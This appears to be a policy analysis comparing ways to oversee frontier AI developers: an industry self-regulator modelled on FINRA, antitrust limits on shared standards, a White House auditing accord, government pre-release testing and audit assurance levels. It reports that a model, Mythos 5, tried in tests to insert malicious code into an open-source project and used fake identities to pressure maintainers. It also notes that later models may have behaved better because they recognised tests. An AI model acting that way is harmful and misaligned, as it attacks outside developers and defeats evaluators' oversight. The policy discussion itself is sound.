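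According to 李, the working group had also not decided whether the authority would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which some members considered short of resources. The group had discussed possible leaders but had not yet approached some of them. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

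FINRA's power comes from federal law, which since 1938 has allowed associations of brokers to police their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. Nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public has to join FINRA, which can fine, suspend or expel members. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them, and it hears appeals against FINRA's penalties. FINRA's board has more members from outside the industry than from within it.

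The planned AI authority would have none of this support. Its members could sign contracts allowing it to fine them, but unless those contracts prevented it, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models. The authority's rulings would not bind a developer that never joined.

Congress could make membership compulsory, but it would probably also have to provide for government review. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to shut a company out of its industry without such a review. A private AI authority with legal power to block a model would raise much the same problem.

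FINRA's record is mixed even though the SEC oversees it. Its own review in 2009 found that it and its predecessor had missed several warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud of about $7 billion. The SEC had missed warnings about him too, so public oversight can also fail. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, concludes from financial history that self-regulators can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. That seems right for an AI authority whose largest funders would also be the companies it most needs to restrain.

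### When competitors agree on standards

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts usually accept technical standards because they can help customers, but not when companies use them to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. The US Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying. Six years earlier, in *Hydrolevel*, the Court had held a standards body liable after volunteers from one company used an interpretation of the body's code to make a competitor's product look unsafe.

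A frontier AI standard could exclude rivals without anyone intending it. If the required tests cost $5 million per model, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on testing one model, while a start-up with $20 million would spend a quarter. Developers of open models would struggle to comply with a rule that they monitor how people use their models, because they cannot see what happens after a download. Such a rule might have a sound safety reason and still help the companies that wrote it. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with those companies, so he has his own interest in the matter. He accepts the need for guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect.

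The legal risk also depends on what competitors agree to do. If they agree on how to measure a model's ability to write malicious code, each can still decide what to release. Agreeing to delay their models would be much riskier because it would directly restrict what customers could buy. The companies behind the planned authority have to keep these subjects separate, especially since the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive in September for slower AI development.

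A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust damages if they notify the government and follow open, balanced procedures. It does not protect the companies that take part. FINRA has a stronger defence, because courts have held that close supervision by the SEC can displace antitrust law. Besides making the AI authority more credible, a government supervisor would therefore reduce its members' legal risk. Under California's SB 813, the state must instead convene working groups that include both engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts, and the state agency makes the final decision.

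### The White House accord

Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies had signed a White House accord in September that contained four commitments but no dates. They agreed on the dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who used to run the SEC.

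| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The accord is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The list of deadlines does not specify what the auditors must examine, who qualifies as an auditor, or whether anyone outside the company will read the results.

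The order of the dates is also odd, because each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have standards to audit against. The auditor could use that month to learn how the company works. But if the auditor helps write the standards, it will later be checking its own advice, which California's register will prohibit for audits under state law.

The accord is still useful because it starts a year before the Illinois audits and includes Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed a federal regulator. However, it would probably not replace those audits. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act only if the federal requirements for independent audits and incident reports are substantially equivalent.

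### A model launched without the government's testers

Government testers usually need the developer's permission. In September 2026, Anthropic launched its model Mythos 5.1 without first giving UK AISI access, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Brinsa. It was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from a frontier release. Anthropic has not explained why, and Brinsa notes that the decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's.

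During UK AISI's tests in July, the previous model, Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and then created fake identities to pressure its maintainers. The institute had good reason to examine the next version before release, but it had no legal power to require this.

UK AISI tested Mythos 5.1 later, in its October simulations, and saw almost no attempted attacks on outsiders. If there had been many, the institute would have found them only after the launch.

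American testers have a similar problem. The US government has pushed developers to submit models a month before release, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, but the review is voluntary. A government institute also answers to politicians. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes", and an institute under a president with that view may get less money or a narrower task.

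The EU has given its officials stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, fine a developer that refuses, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. These powers began to apply in August 2026. They do not require a developer to wait for approval before release, so a developer can still launch a model before the Commission evaluates it.

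### Levels of assurance

An auditor who has read documents for two weeks can sign a statement similar to that of an auditor who has spent three months interviewing staff and repeating tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between such audits. Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and now leads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI developers.

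At level 1, the lowest, auditors examine one system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the developer gives them. At higher levels, they need more access to confidential information and examine more of the company. At level 4, auditors would monitor the developer continuously and could detect deliberate deception, which might be enough to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The top levels depend partly on methods that researchers have not yet developed.

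The levels would be useful in Illinois, where the law requires an audit but does not specify its depth. Readers of a report marked "level 1" would know that the auditor had mostly trusted the developer's evidence. The state could later raise the required level without rewriting the rest of the Act.

Such a scale can mislead readers, as the Common Criteria levels did when manufacturers chose what the evaluators checked. An AI audit could reach level 3 against a framework that promises very little. Each report would need to state both the level and the main promises the auditor checked.

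### Who could stop a release?

The arrangements differ most in their expertise and speed. None of the American or British ones can yet prevent a launch.

| | Developers' body | Private auditors in Illinois | Government institute | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Members would pay for it | The developer chooses and pays, but neither may own part of the other | No fees from developers, but political pressure | The developer hires the auditor |
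| Expertise | Probably the best | Scarce | Strong, but short of staff and money in the US | Depends on the auditor |
| Access | Probably good for members' models | A legal right to the necessary documents | By permission in the UK and US | No published minimum |
| Speed | Could update tests in weeks | One audit a year | Could test before each release | Quick to start, with no date for results |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None | None in the UK and US | None |

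Each body could sensibly do the part of the work it does best. The developers' body could design and update tests. Private auditors could check whether companies keep their promises throughout the year, including between releases. A government institute, with a legal right to see the model, could test for the most dangerous abilities before release. Only a public authority should have the power to delay a launch because, unlike a group of competitors, it is accountable to courts and voters.

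A government with the power to block a model could also abuse it, for example to punish a company it dislikes or to help a domestic rival. Published criteria, a fixed time limit and a right of appeal would reduce this risk. If the institute had 30 days to object, for example, a developer could plan its launch around the test, and a shortage of government staff could not block a model indefinitely. Some dangerous models would still pass because of the limits of testing.

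The law would also have to assign the burden of proof when the evidence is ambiguous. UK AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the tests, and Brinsa points out that release currently depends on the developer's interpretation. If developers had to prove that the improvement was real, a safe model might be delayed for months during further research, but if the institute had to prove that it was not, the model would be released with the question unresolved.
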